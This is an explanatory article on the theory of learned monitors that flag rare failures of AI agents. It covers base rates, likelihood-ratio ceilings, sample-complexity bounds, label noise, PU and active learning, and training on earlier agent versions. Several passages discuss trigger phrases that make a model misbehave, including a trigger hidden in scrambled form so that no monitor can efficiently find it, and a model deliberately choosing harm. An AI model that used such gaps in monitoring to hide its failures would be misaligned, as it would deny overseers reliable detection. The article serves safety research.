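# Detecting rare failures with learned monitors: what learning theory and complexity theory allow

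## What is a learned monitor, and when does it detect rare failures reliably?

A learned monitor is a trained classifier that reads the inputs, outputs or internal states of another system, the *watched model*, and raises an alarm when that system appears to be failing. Training fits the alarm rule to labelled cases, which are either *failure examples*, where the watched model failed, or *normal examples*, where it did not. These cases come from the *training distribution*, which may differ from the distribution of cases that the monitor meets in use.

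Learned monitors predate language models. Computer security researchers have worked on intrusion detectors since about 1980, and some early ones learned what normal activity on a computer looks like. In reinforcement learning, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the starting conditions alone, whether a simulated car would hit a wall or a simulated humanoid would fall (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety theory group, assumes a "catastrophe detector" that inspects an AI system's proposed action for large-scale harm, but says that nobody yet knows how to build one with all the required properties.

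Two designs are common for language models. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the watched model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. A *prompted monitor* is itself a language model, instructed to judge whether a case is a failure. A probe needs *white-box access*, meaning its builders can read the watched model's weights and internal states. A prompted monitor that reads only transcripts can work with *black-box access*, which allows only querying the model.

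The running example is a language-model agent that handles 10 million tasks and, in one task per million, loses data its user wanted to keep. Its *failure rate*, p, is 0.000001, so the monitor has 10 failures to detect.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

*Recall* is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it does not flag. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor for the agent has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which would be respectable on most benchmarks. It catches 9 of the 10 failures but also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 normal tasks, so fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms is correct.

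Bayes' theorem gives the general form. With recall r and false-alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are true = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

For half of the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so f must be about p·r, or 9 in 10 million. Recall is 90% throughout the table, and only the false-alarm rate varies.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million tasks | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
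|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.00009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same calculation for a small computer installation with a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Cutting recall to 70% at that false-alarm rate lowers the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%, whereas raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 with perfect recall lowers it to 2%. Axelsson also thought that an operator would soon ignore an alarm that was wrong half the time. He based this on studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships, as he had no experiments on intrusion detection to support it.

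How bad 10,000 false alarms are depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm shuts the agent down, the monitor is useless. If it sends the transcript to a reviewer who needs five minutes, reviewers spend roughly 830 hours to find nine failures. That is a lot of work if the failures are lost files, but very little if it averts a disaster. The monitor works well as a first filter before a slower, better check, because it cuts the number of transcripts a thousandfold and keeps nine tenths of the failures.

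Overall accuracy is no guide here at all. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 99.9999% of the agent's tasks.

### The ceiling on any monitor

Better training can remove only part of a monitor's error. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the best possible rule for telling two sources of data apart, meaning the rule that makes one kind of error as rare as possible for a fixed rate of the other. The two errors are rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one, which they compared to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They left it to the user to decide which error is worse.

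A monitor receives a reading x from each case, such as a transcript, a vector of activations, or a count of suspicious commands. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of x when the watched model fails divided by its probability in normal operation. A monitor that alarms whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold has the highest recall of any monitor with the same false-alarm rate (the Neyman-Pearson lemma).

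The proof is an exchange argument that compares the ratio rule with any other rule that has the same false-alarm rate. Removing the cases that both rules flag leaves two groups, the cases that only the ratio rule flags and the cases that only the other rule flags, which are equally probable in normal operation. Every case in the first group has a ratio above the threshold, and every case in the second has a ratio at or below it. Failures are therefore at least as likely to fall in the first group as in the second, so the other rule is no more likely to detect a failure than the ratio rule.

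*Total variation distance* turns this into a single number. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of cases, and it runs from 0, where the distributions are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap. The cases that a monitor flags form one such set. Failures fall in it with a probability equal to the recall, and normal cases with a probability equal to the false-alarm rate, so

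recall − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this inequality to study detectors of machine-written text, and show that a likelihood-ratio detector achieves the upper bound exactly. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) emphasizes the limit this implies. A detector cannot reach 90% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate unless the distance is at least 0.89. Neither the inequality nor that figure depends on the data being text.

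A small case shows the ceiling at work. Let the monitor read only how many delete commands the agent issued, and suppose the probabilities are these:

| Reading | Probability in normal tasks | Probability in failures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delete commands | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Several | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

A monitor that alarms on "several" delete commands has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. One that alarms on any delete command has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The second monitor's recall exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.70, which is the total variation distance, so no other rule based on the same reading can achieve a larger difference. A fifth of the failures involve no delete command, perhaps because the agent overwrote the files instead, and this monitor cannot distinguish them from most ordinary tasks.

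For rare failures, though, the ceiling is too loose. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alarm is true are the prior odds of failure, about one to a million, multiplied by r/f. An even chance that an alarm is true would require r/f to be about a million, but r/f can't exceed 50, the largest likelihood ratio in the table. So at best about one alarm in 20,000 is true, whatever threshold the builders set. A common summary score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), doesn't reflect this. AUROC is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random normal case, with ties counting half. A coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect monitor scores 1, and the delete-command monitor scores 0.87.

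The ceiling applies to a particular input to the monitor, not to the watched model itself, so a richer input can raise it. Adding activations to the transcript, for example, can never reduce the total variation distance. Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize that collecting many independent samples from the same source, such as a hundred posts from one account, also helps. The distance between the two possible sources then approaches 1 exponentially fast, even when single posts are nearly indistinguishable. A monitor seldom has such samples, because the agent loses the data once, in one task, and the steps within that task are far from independent. Rerunning the same task many times comes closer to independent sampling, provided that the task can be rerun and the failure recurs.

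The lemma applies only to two fully specified distributions. Neyman and Pearson showed that with several alternatives there may be no single best rule. For example, if normal readings cluster around zero, alarming on high values is best for detecting failures that raise the reading, and alarming on low values is best for those that lower it. A monitor tuned to one kind of failure can therefore be optimal for that kind and poor at detecting another.

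### Learning the rule from examples

The builders of a monitor don't know the two distributions, so they must find a rule from labelled cases. *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard theory of how many random examples this takes. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) builds on a model by Leslie Valiant and defines PAC learning as follows. The learner receives examples drawn at random from some distribution and labelled by a true rule, which belongs to a fixed class of possible rules. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a rule that disagrees with the true one on at most a share ε of new cases from the same distribution. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every distribution and every true rule in the class.

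In the simplest example, an agent fails exactly when the number of files it changes lies between two unknown limits. A monitor can learn to raise an alarm for every number from the smallest to the largest seen among the failure examples. This interval always lies inside the true one, so the monitor never raises a false alarm. It can only miss failures near the two limits, and it misses many of them only if the random examples included none near one of the limits. About 740 random examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution.

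That guarantee does not ensure that the monitor detects any failures in the running example. A sample of 740 random tasks will almost certainly contain no failures, in which case the learner returns an empty interval and the monitor never raises an alarm. It is then wrong on only one task in a million, far below the 1% error the guarantee allows, but its recall is zero. Guaranteeing 90% recall requires an ε of a tenth of the failure rate, or 1 in 10 million, and the number of random examples needed grows as ε shrinks.

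The number of examples needed also depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The *VC dimension*, d, measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For two points on a line, some interval contains neither, some only the left, some only the right, and some both, so intervals can produce all four labellings. They cannot produce every labelling of three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Intervals therefore have d = 2. Unions of up to s intervals have d = 2s, and if the number of intervals has no limit, d is infinite. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that the number of examples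 has to grow at least in proportion to d/ε.

A *structured failure* follows a rule of limited complexity or has a common cause, rather than being scattered at random over the cases. The VC dimension d of a finite class of rules is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in it, so a rule that fits into 100 bits comes from a class with d of at most 100.

A failure with a simple structure can be easy to learn from examples but hard to find by random sampling. Suppose the agent loses data whenever its instructions contain one particular phrase of eight words. An input containing that phrase is a *trigger*, an input on which a model behaves differently from how it behaves almost everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10³² possible phrases, so the class of rules "alarm if the phrase occurs", with one rule per phrase, has a VC dimension of at most 106. Someone could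 find the phrase by comparing two or three failing transcripts, but they may never see a failing transcript if they draw tasks at random.

Uesato and colleagues used falls by earlier versions of a humanoid agent to predict falls by the final one. The final agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training, so its own record held too few falls to train a classifier. Earlier versions fell far more often and in similar ways. Searching with a predictor trained on those earlier falls took about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing, in the median case, to find starting conditions that made the final agent fall. The researchers used the predictor to search for failures before deployment, which is easier than raising alarms in use because a search can tolerate many wrong guesses. They noted that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing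 like those of its predecessors.

The Alignment Research Center considers structure that sampling would never reveal. For example, a failure might occur only when 20 internal features of a network are active together, each of which is active in one case in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Billions of samples will contain no instance of it, but someone who can identify the features can compute the probability without seeing a failure. This result depends heavily on independence, because if all 20 features had a common cause, the probability could be as high as one in a hundred. In its experiments, the group had not yet beaten estimates from importance sampling, a standard method that draws dangerous-looking inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

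### Three kinds of limit

A monitor can fall short of the ceiling for three separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

The training distribution contains the failures that matter, but the sample has **too few examples** of them, so many rules still fit. In the interval example, a single failure at 420 changed files leaves both limits almost undetermined. More data from the same source would solve this problem, and the only question is how much is needed.

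**The training data may not determine the answer.** Two rules can agree on everything in the training distribution but disagree on cases that arise in use. If no training task changes more than 1,000 files, no number of training tasks will show whether the agent also fails when it changes 5,000. Axelsson notes a version of this problem in computer security, where detectors that look for the signatures of known attacks have difficulty with unknown ones. Only a different source of data, or an assumption about how failures carry over from one region to another, can help.

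**The right rule can take too long to compute.** The available information determines the right rule, but no *efficient* procedure can find it. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Suppose the watched model stores its eight-word trigger only in scrambled form and checks each input against that. The weights then determine the trigger. If no method is faster than trying phrases one by one, finding it could require up to 10³² tries, which would take around 3 × 10¹⁵ years at a billion phrases per second.

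Blumer and colleagues treat the number of examples a learner needs separately from its computing time. Their characterisation by VC dimension allows the learner unlimited time, and even allows rules that no computer could find. For efficient learning, they also require a fast procedure for finding some rule in the class that fits the sample. Finding the *simplest* rule that fits is in general NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe there is none. The Neyman-Pearson lemma likewise identifies the best test without guaranteeing that anyone can run it. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) uses a simplified likelihood ratio, restricted to low-degree polynomials, to predict when a good test exists but no efficient one does.

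### How far a worst-case theorem reaches

Most of the theorems on these limits are worst-case results. A lower bound on examples typically means that for every learner given fewer than a certain number of examples, there are a distribution and a true rule in the class on which it fails. This rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions and rules in the class with so few examples. It doesn't establish whether the agent in the running example, with its actual users and bugs, is one of the cases where the learner fails.

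Learning under every distribution can be much harder than learning under the one that occurs in practice. No number of examples is enough to learn arbitrary finite unions of intervals under every distribution, because their VC dimension is infinite. But if the reading takes only a thousand distinct values in practice, a table with a thousand entries will do. Theorists study learning under one fixed distribution as a separate problem. *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) describes Benedek and Itai's characterisation of what is learnable in that setting. Computational hardness results are limited in a similar way. They describe how the computation needed for the hardest instances grows with size, so a particular instance may still be easy.

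Positive theorems also need careful interpretation. A PAC guarantee holds for every distribution, but the form given above assumes that the labels are correct, that the true rule lies in the chosen class, and that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training data. All three assumptions may well fail at once for a monitor of a deployed agent.

The Alignment Research Center argues that even if computational obstacles prevent accurate estimates of failure probability, estimates "good enough" to reduce catastrophic behaviour might still be possible. It reasons that a model that sometimes deliberately chooses harm would fail far more often than one that could only cause harm by accident, so a crude estimate might tell them apart.

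## How many examples of a failure does a monitor need?

A monitor that never raises an alarm has an overall error equal to the failure rate, p, so a low overall error guarantees some recall only if it is below p. If a monitor's overall error is at most m·p, it misses at most a fraction m of failures, even if all of its mistakes are misses. The simplest way to guarantee a miss rate of at most m is therefore to set a PAC learner's target overall error to ε = m·p.

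This takes on the order of d/ε random examples, or d/(m·p). For a class of rules with d = 100 and a permitted miss rate of 10%, ε is 1 in 10 million, and the builders need around a billion labelled tasks, about 1,000 of them failures. The agent's record of 10 million tasks contains only 10 failures. A sample of d/(m·p) tasks contains d/m failures whatever p is, so rarity mainly affects how long the builders must wait for the failures.

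### How firm the billion is

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) random examples to guarantee, with 99% confidence, an error of at most ε for every distribution and every rule in the class. For the agent, that is 31 million tasks, which would include about 31 failures. They did not try hard to find the best constant, and a variant of the argument for the learner's average error gives (d − 1)/(2eε), or about 180 million tasks. A constant multiple of (d/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples is enough for any method that returns a rule from the class that fits all its examples. That is 16 billion tasks before multiplying by the constant. The estimate of a billion is a rough middle value between these bounds.

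Applied to the agent, the lower bound uses a distribution in which one routine task has nearly all the probability and 99 rare tasks share the remaining 8 in 10 million equally. Any subset of the rare tasks may be the failing ones. A sample of 31 million contains about 25 draws of rare tasks, so at least 74 of the 99 typically never appear. The learner has no information about those and has to guess. On average half the guesses are wrong, which gives an error of about 3 in 10 million, three times what the guarantee permits. Neither unlimited computing power nor a freer choice of rule helps.

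However, the theorem limits overall error, not recall. In this distribution, a monitor that alarms on all 99 rare tasks catches every failure, and on average about half of its alarms are false. The theorem is not an obstacle for builders who can accept that many false alarms.

High recall is harder to achieve when failures look like many harmless rare events. Suppose the agent has 100 bugs, each triggered by a different unusual command and responsible for 1% of the data-loss failures. Normal tasks contain so many equally unusual commands that no log covers them all. Flagging every unusual command would give reviewers too many false alarms, so the monitor can learn to catch a bug only from a task in which that bug caused a failure. The chance that k failures include none from a given bug is 0.99 to the power k, which falls to 10% at about k = 230. Catching 90% of failures therefore takes about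 230 examples, or about 230 million random tasks if one task in a million fails.

The eight-word trigger phrase is at the other extreme. If each rule flags the transcripts that contain one particular phrase, the rules can label k transcripts in every possible way only if each transcript contains at least 2^(k−1) different phrases. If no transcript has more than 1,000, the VC dimension is at most 10, and d/m is at most 100 failures. In practice, two or three failing transcripts would usually be enough, because few other phrases occur in all of them. A count based on VC dimension covers the worst rule in the class and the worst distribution of transcripts, so a strongly structured failure can need far fewer examples.

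### Misses and false alarms draw on different data

Overall error adds together two mistakes for which the supply of data is very different. Training normally minimises the total loss, which is

p × (average loss on failures) + (1 − p) × (average loss on normal cases).

When p is tiny, the first term hardly matters, so training often produces a rule that always predicts the common class (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023, *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*). The standard remedy is to weight the examples so that the two averages count equally, which gives the *balanced risk*.

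Aghbalou and colleagues bounded the sampling error separately for failures and normal cases. For failures, the gap between a rule's average loss in the sample and its true average loss is at most on the order of √(d/(np)), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of random cases and np is the expected number of failures among them. This bound holds for all rules in the class at once. For normal cases, the same formula holds with n(1 − p) in place of np. Estimating the miss rate to within m this way takes about d/m² failures, or 10,000 in the example. Under an extra condition, which logistic regression with bounded weights can satisfy, the excess error shrinks in proportion to d/(np), and 1,000 failures are enough again. Earlier bounds shrank only as 1/(p√n), which would require about 10¹⁶ tasks.

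A monitor can also need more examples when the labels have no randomness, if the true rule lies outside the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. Every case has one right answer, but no rule in the class gives all of them. For some classes, the number of examples then has to grow as d/ε², where ε is now the excess error over the best rule in the class. With ε at 1 in 10 million, that is again 10¹⁶. Rare failures need fewer examples than this worst case because the silent monitor has an error of only p. The requirement is then about d·p/ε², or 10 billion tasks, which agrees with the bound of Aghbalou and colleagues.

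The table gives the figures for d = 100, a 10% miss rate and one failure per million tasks. All rows except the first two leave out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Failures in the sample | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on overall error | 31 | 31 million |
| A hundred equally common bugs | 230 | 230 million |
| Exact rule in the class | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| No exact rule in the class | 10,000 | 10 billion |

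Aghbalou and colleagues also analysed a monitor that compares each new case with its k nearest neighbours in the data and raises an alarm if failures are more common among them than overall. It works once k·p is large, so at one failure per million a neighbourhood has to contain many millions of cases. In their simulations with 10,000 cases, this rule did no better than chance when k·p was small. For logistic regression, the excess error fell in proportion to 1/(np), as predicted. The lowest simulated failure rate was about one in a thousand, so the support for much rarer failures comes from the theorem.

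Balancing keeps the monitor from staying silent, but it makes the monitor alarm too often. The rule with the lowest balanced risk alarms whenever a reading is at least as likely in a failure as in a normal case. With the delete-command reading, it alarms on any delete command, and only about one alarm in 125,000 is true. Builders still have to set a much stricter threshold, and they need normal examples to do it. Learning a rule with a false-alarm rate of 9 in 10 million takes around d divided by that rate, or 110 million normal tasks. These are easy to get because the agent produces a million of them for every failure.

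In one broad setting, even an unlimited supply of normal examples cannot make up for a shortage of failures. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) proved this in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*. They assume a single numerical reading whose probability density varies smoothly within each class, and they test on equal numbers of both classes. In the worst case, any method's expected excess error is at least 1/600 divided by the cube root of the number of failures in the training data, even with infinitely many normal examples. Even a learner that knows the normal distribution perfectly has to judge whether failures are more or less likely than normal cases at each reading, and only examples of failures help it estimate how likely failures are.

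The constant 1/600 makes the bound tiny, at less than 0.02% with 1,000 failures. The rate is more informative, because the researchers also found a method that achieves it. At this rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many failures. The theorem assumes no structure except smoothness, so the bound need not hold for a failure with a sharp rule, such as the trigger phrase.

Experiments agree with the direction of the theorem. Chatterji and colleagues trained image classifiers on unequal numbers of two classes and found that extra examples of the rare class raised accuracy sharply, while extra examples of the common class added little. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found that extra normal cases also add little to tests of whether a feature is related to a rare event. They fixed the number of events at 100, set the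 feature's average 0.2 standard deviations higher for events than for normal cases, and added only normal cases. The power of the test levelled off well below 1, because with 100 events the difference is at most two standard errors, however many normal cases there are. A test at the usual 5% level detects a difference of that size about half the time.

This suggests discarding most normal examples. When comparing two averages, five normal cases per failure give a standard error only 10% larger than an infinite number would. Chatterji and colleagues report that discarding 97% of the data in CelebA, a face-image benchmark, did not reduce accuracy on the worst-served group. But on MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy was 69% with discarding and 78% with the best method that kept the data.

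The case for discarding normal tasks is even weaker for a monitor, because its false-alarm rate has to be so low. With 1,000 failures and 5,000 normal tasks, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 normal task in 10,000 will more often than not flag none of the 5,000, and so will one that flags 1 in a million. Random discarding can also remove every example of an uncommon but harmless feature. If a harmless command occurs in one normal task in 100,000, a random 5,000 will contain no instance of it 95% of the time, and the monitor then can't learn to ignore it. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) analyses this risk for regression.

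A more careful option is to keep normal examples with unequal probabilities and then correct the model's estimated odds of failure, as in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021). The paper's theory assumes that failure is unlikely on every kind of input. This is true of car crashes, because a crash is unlikely even for a driver who is on the phone. The assumption does not hold for Covid infections, which are not rare among people who live with an infected relative, or when a trigger makes failure nearly certain.

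### When labels are wrong more often than the system fails

Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of normal tasks as failures. In a billion tasks, they would mark about a million normal tasks as failures alongside the 1,000 real ones, so only about one in a thousand failure labels would be correct. How much this matters depends on the structure of the failure.

If the labelling errors are random, the examples labelled as failures are a mixture of 99.9% normal tasks and 0.1% real failures. A reading of "several" delete commands is 50 times as likely in a real failure as in a normal task, but only about 1.05 times as likely in this mixture, so the pattern almost disappears. A trigger phrase is much easier to detect, because nearly every task with the phrase is labelled a failure, compared with one in a thousand other tasks. A handful of tasks with the phrase is enough to show the difference.

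Independent second opinions also reduce random errors. Having two more reviewers check each of the million flagged tasks takes two million more reviews, and if each reviewer errs independently on 0.1% of the tasks, about one false label remains.

Systematic errors are far more damaging. Suppose every reviewer mistakes one kind of data loss for a deliberate clean-up, and this kind makes up a tenth of all failures. The reviewers then mislabel only one task in 10 million, but their labels perfectly fit the rule "this kind is harmless". More labels from the same reviewers won't correct the mistake, however many there are, and second opinions won't either, because every reviewer makes it. A monitor can't be guaranteed to achieve a 10% miss rate if systematic errors may affect more than about one label in 10 million.

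### Choosing which tasks to label

Labelling a billion tasks is expensive, and nearly all of them will have gone fine. *Active learning* can greatly reduce the number of labels needed by letting the learner look at unlabelled cases and choose which ones a person should label. Take the agent that fails exactly when the number of files it changes lies between two limits, and suppose it never changes more than 10,000. Once the builders know one failing task, they can find each limit with about 14 labels by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, provided the log contains tasks of every size.

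Finding the first failure takes the most labels. If the builders have no idea where the failing range lies, they must label tasks more or less at random. With 10 failures among 10 million tasks, they will label about 900,000 tasks on average before they find one, and then about 28 more.

The theory measures this difficulty with the *disagreement coefficient*, which *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) defines as follows. For a given rule and share r, the nearby rules are those in the class that differ from the given rule on at most a share r of cases. The share of cases on which at least two nearby rules disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all rules and all r. For the silent monitor, the nearby rules include every interval that covers at most a share r of the tasks. These intervals can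 lie anywhere, so at least two nearby rules disagree about each task, and the ratio is 1/r. At r = p the ratio is a million, which is the expected number of labels per failure under random search.

Label errors also limit how much active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, cite a bound for problems with a bounded disagreement coefficient. Out of T cases, the learner asks for labels on the order of η·T + d·log²T, where η is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves. They also argue that no active learner can avoid the η·T term in general. For a billion tasks and d = 100, the second term is only about 43,000. But if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, η is about 0.001 and the first term is a million. If the labels are perfect and the best rule misses 100 of 1,000 failures, the first term is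 only 100. Active learning therefore saves the most labels when the labels are accurate and somebody has already found a failure.

Unlike the learners in these theorems, which can only choose among cases in the log, people building a monitor can often construct tasks and run the agent on them. This helps if they can guess roughly what to try, but if they can't, it gives no bound on how long the first failure will take to find.

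### Failure reports and an unlabelled log

Many operators have a different kind of record, in which some users have reported losing data and nobody has checked the other tasks, so the rest of the log mixes normal tasks with unreported failures. Learning from one labelled class plus unlabelled cases is called *PU learning*, for "positive and unlabelled". It is a separate problem from learning from normal examples alone. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) analyse how many cases of each kind PU learning requires.

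The basic method picks, from the rules that flag every reported failure, the one that flags the fewest tasks in the log. Suppose that the true rule is in the class and that the reports are a random sample of the failures. Then with about d/m reports (1,000 in the example), ignoring a logarithmic factor, any rule that flags them all misses at most about 10% of failures. The true rule also flags all the reports, so the chosen rule flags no more of the log than the true rule does. Each false alarm in the log must therefore be matched by a failure that the chosen rule misses, so its false alarms can't much outnumber its misses. The log needs on the order of d/ε tasks, or a billion, for this comparison to be accurate.

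PU learning therefore avoids labelling normal tasks, but it requires as many failures as before. In the worst case, no method can do much better. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that the number of labelled examples must grow in proportion to d divided by the permitted error, however long the unlabelled log is.

Some classes of monitor can be learned from failure examples alone, without the log of unlabelled cases. The interval monitor is one of these, but a linear probe with two or more inputs needs the unlabelled cases as well. According to a result that Mansouri and Ben-David recover, this depends on how complicated a region can be formed by overlapping several rules from the class. Overlapping intervals only gives shorter intervals, but overlapping the half-spaces that linear probes define can give polygons with any number of sides.

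Users probably notice some kinds of data loss more than others, so reports are seldom a random sample of failures. If some failures appear in the reports at only r times their true rate, the builders need 1/r times as many reports. With r = 0.1, they need 10,000 reports instead of 1,000.

The guarantee is weaker if no rule in the class fits exactly and nobody knows the failure rate p. Mansouri and Ben-David showed that, for p below one half, the best possible guarantee is then an error of (1 − p)/p times that of the best rule in the class. For the agent this factor is about a million. If the best rule has an error of 1 in 10 million, the guarantee allows an error of 10%, which is 100,000 times the error of a monitor that never raises an alarm. The guarantee is this weak because nobody can tell from the log alone whether tasks outside the reported pattern are normal or are failures of a kind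 the class can't describe. Knowing p solves this problem, although the general bound on the number of examples then grows as d/ε² for both sorts of example.

Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David combined the two approaches. Their learner picks tasks for review, and the reviewer can confirm only one class, and does so only some of the time. If the share of that class is known, the number of review requests grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but also with the square of the disagreement coefficient. For intervals around the silent monitor, a coefficient of a million gives a square of 10¹², which is more than the number of labels needed to cover all billion tasks. Their algorithm also starts from an unlabelled sample that grows as 1/ε². With d = 100, ε at 1 in 10 million and a coefficient of only 1, the formula gives a sample of about 2 × 10²¹ tasks. These are the first guarantees for the combined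 problem, but they are not yet practical for failures this rare.

### Borrowing failures from weaker versions

The remaining way to get more failures is to collect them from a system that fails more often. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2018 with the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes. Their predictor received the starting position and information about the agent's version, such as how far its training had progressed, so it could learn from the frequent falls of early versions and still make predictions for the final one.

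The paper illustrates the idea with an idealised case in which the probability of failure is a product g(x)·h(v), where g depends on the starting conditions x and h on the version v. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it produces failure examples 1,000 times as fast, and all of them help to learn g. The final version's h remains hard to estimate, but searching for failures doesn't require it, because the search only involves ranking starting conditions. In the data-loss example, a predecessor that failed once in a thousand tasks would produce 1,000 failures in a million tasks, while the final agent would take a billion tasks to produce as many.

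To search for a fall, the researchers drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. They also used the predictor in importance sampling to estimate how often the agent fails.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one humanoid fall (median of five agents) | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
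| Find one car crash (median of five agents) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |
| Estimate the car's failure rate equally well | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |

Random testing took 77 hours of computing time to find a humanoid fall. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it. The predictor saves much less when estimating the rate of falls, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fall, while a search for one fall can concentrate on the worst.

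All this depends on early and late failures being alike. To test that, the researchers replayed the starting positions from which the agent had fallen during training, most recent first. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, far more than with the predictor, and for one humanoid agent none of the old positions still produced a fall. The few old car-crash conditions that still counted as valid tests produced no crashes either. Training had evidently fixed many individual failures but left others of the same kind, and the predictor had learned enough about that kind to find them.

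The other test was the accuracy of the estimated failure rates. If the predictor had given very low risk to a whole class of real failures, the estimates would usually have come out too low. They agreed well with a reference value from 20 million random humanoid episodes. But at one fall per 110,000 episodes, the reference contained only about 180 falls. A kind of failure that made up less than one fall in 200 could easily have been absent from it, so the agreement doesn't rule out that the predictor overlooked such a failure. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million episodes would have had about an 82% chance of being absent.

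A monitor trained on failures from early versions of an agent can make two kinds of error on the final version. It can raise false alarms on tasks the final agent handles well, because failures that training has since repaired act as wrong labels. It can also miss failures that are new in the final version or too rare to appear in the borrowed data. Suppose an early version of the agent loses data in one task in a thousand because it mishandles long file names, while the final version loses data only when the trigger phrase is present. The early record contains plenty of failures, but a monitor trained on it will learn to detect long file names rather than the trigger phrase.

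## Can a monitor recognise a kind of failure it was never shown?

When the training data contain no failures of a new kind, a monitor can still be trained on normal examples alone, which are plentiful. It learns what correct operation looks like and raises an alarm at everything else. However, normal examples often don't show where normal operation ends.

### Learning from one side

Suppose the agent works correctly when the number of bytes it writes lies between two unknown limits, and loses data otherwise. This is the earlier interval example with normal tasks and failures swapped. The *tightest fit*, the shortest range that contains every normal task so far, again lies inside the true range, so a monitor that raises an alarm outside it catches every failure, and its only errors are false alarms. After n normal tasks, the chance that the next normal task falls outside this range and causes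 a false alarm is at most 2/(n + 1). With 10 million tasks that is 1 in 5 million, so we would expect about two false alarms and 10 true ones in the next 10 million tasks.

Now suppose the monitor takes two numbers as input, such as bytes read and bytes written, and the agent works correctly on one side of a straight line and fails on the other. The normal region is then a *half-plane*. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, so they are hardly more flexible than intervals. A monitor can learn one from a modest number of normal and failing examples, but not from normal examples alone.

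Suppose there are a billion possible readings, spaced evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, or leave them all on the same side. Every reading may be normal, or a single one may account for all the failures. One failure example would show which reading that is, but a record of 10 million normal tasks spread evenly over the circle leaves 99% of the readings unseen. A monitor that alarms on every unseen reading alarms on 99% of new normal tasks, while one that alarms on only a few will probably miss the failing one. A larger record would help with this circle, but a PAC guarantee has to cover circles with any number of readings.

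*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the general rule from 1989 that a class is learnable from one side exactly when the regions formed by overlapping finitely many of its rules have a finite VC dimension. The tightest fit to the examples is the overlap of all the rules that contain them. Half-planes fail the VC-dimension condition because the polygons they form can pick out any subset of the readings on a circle.

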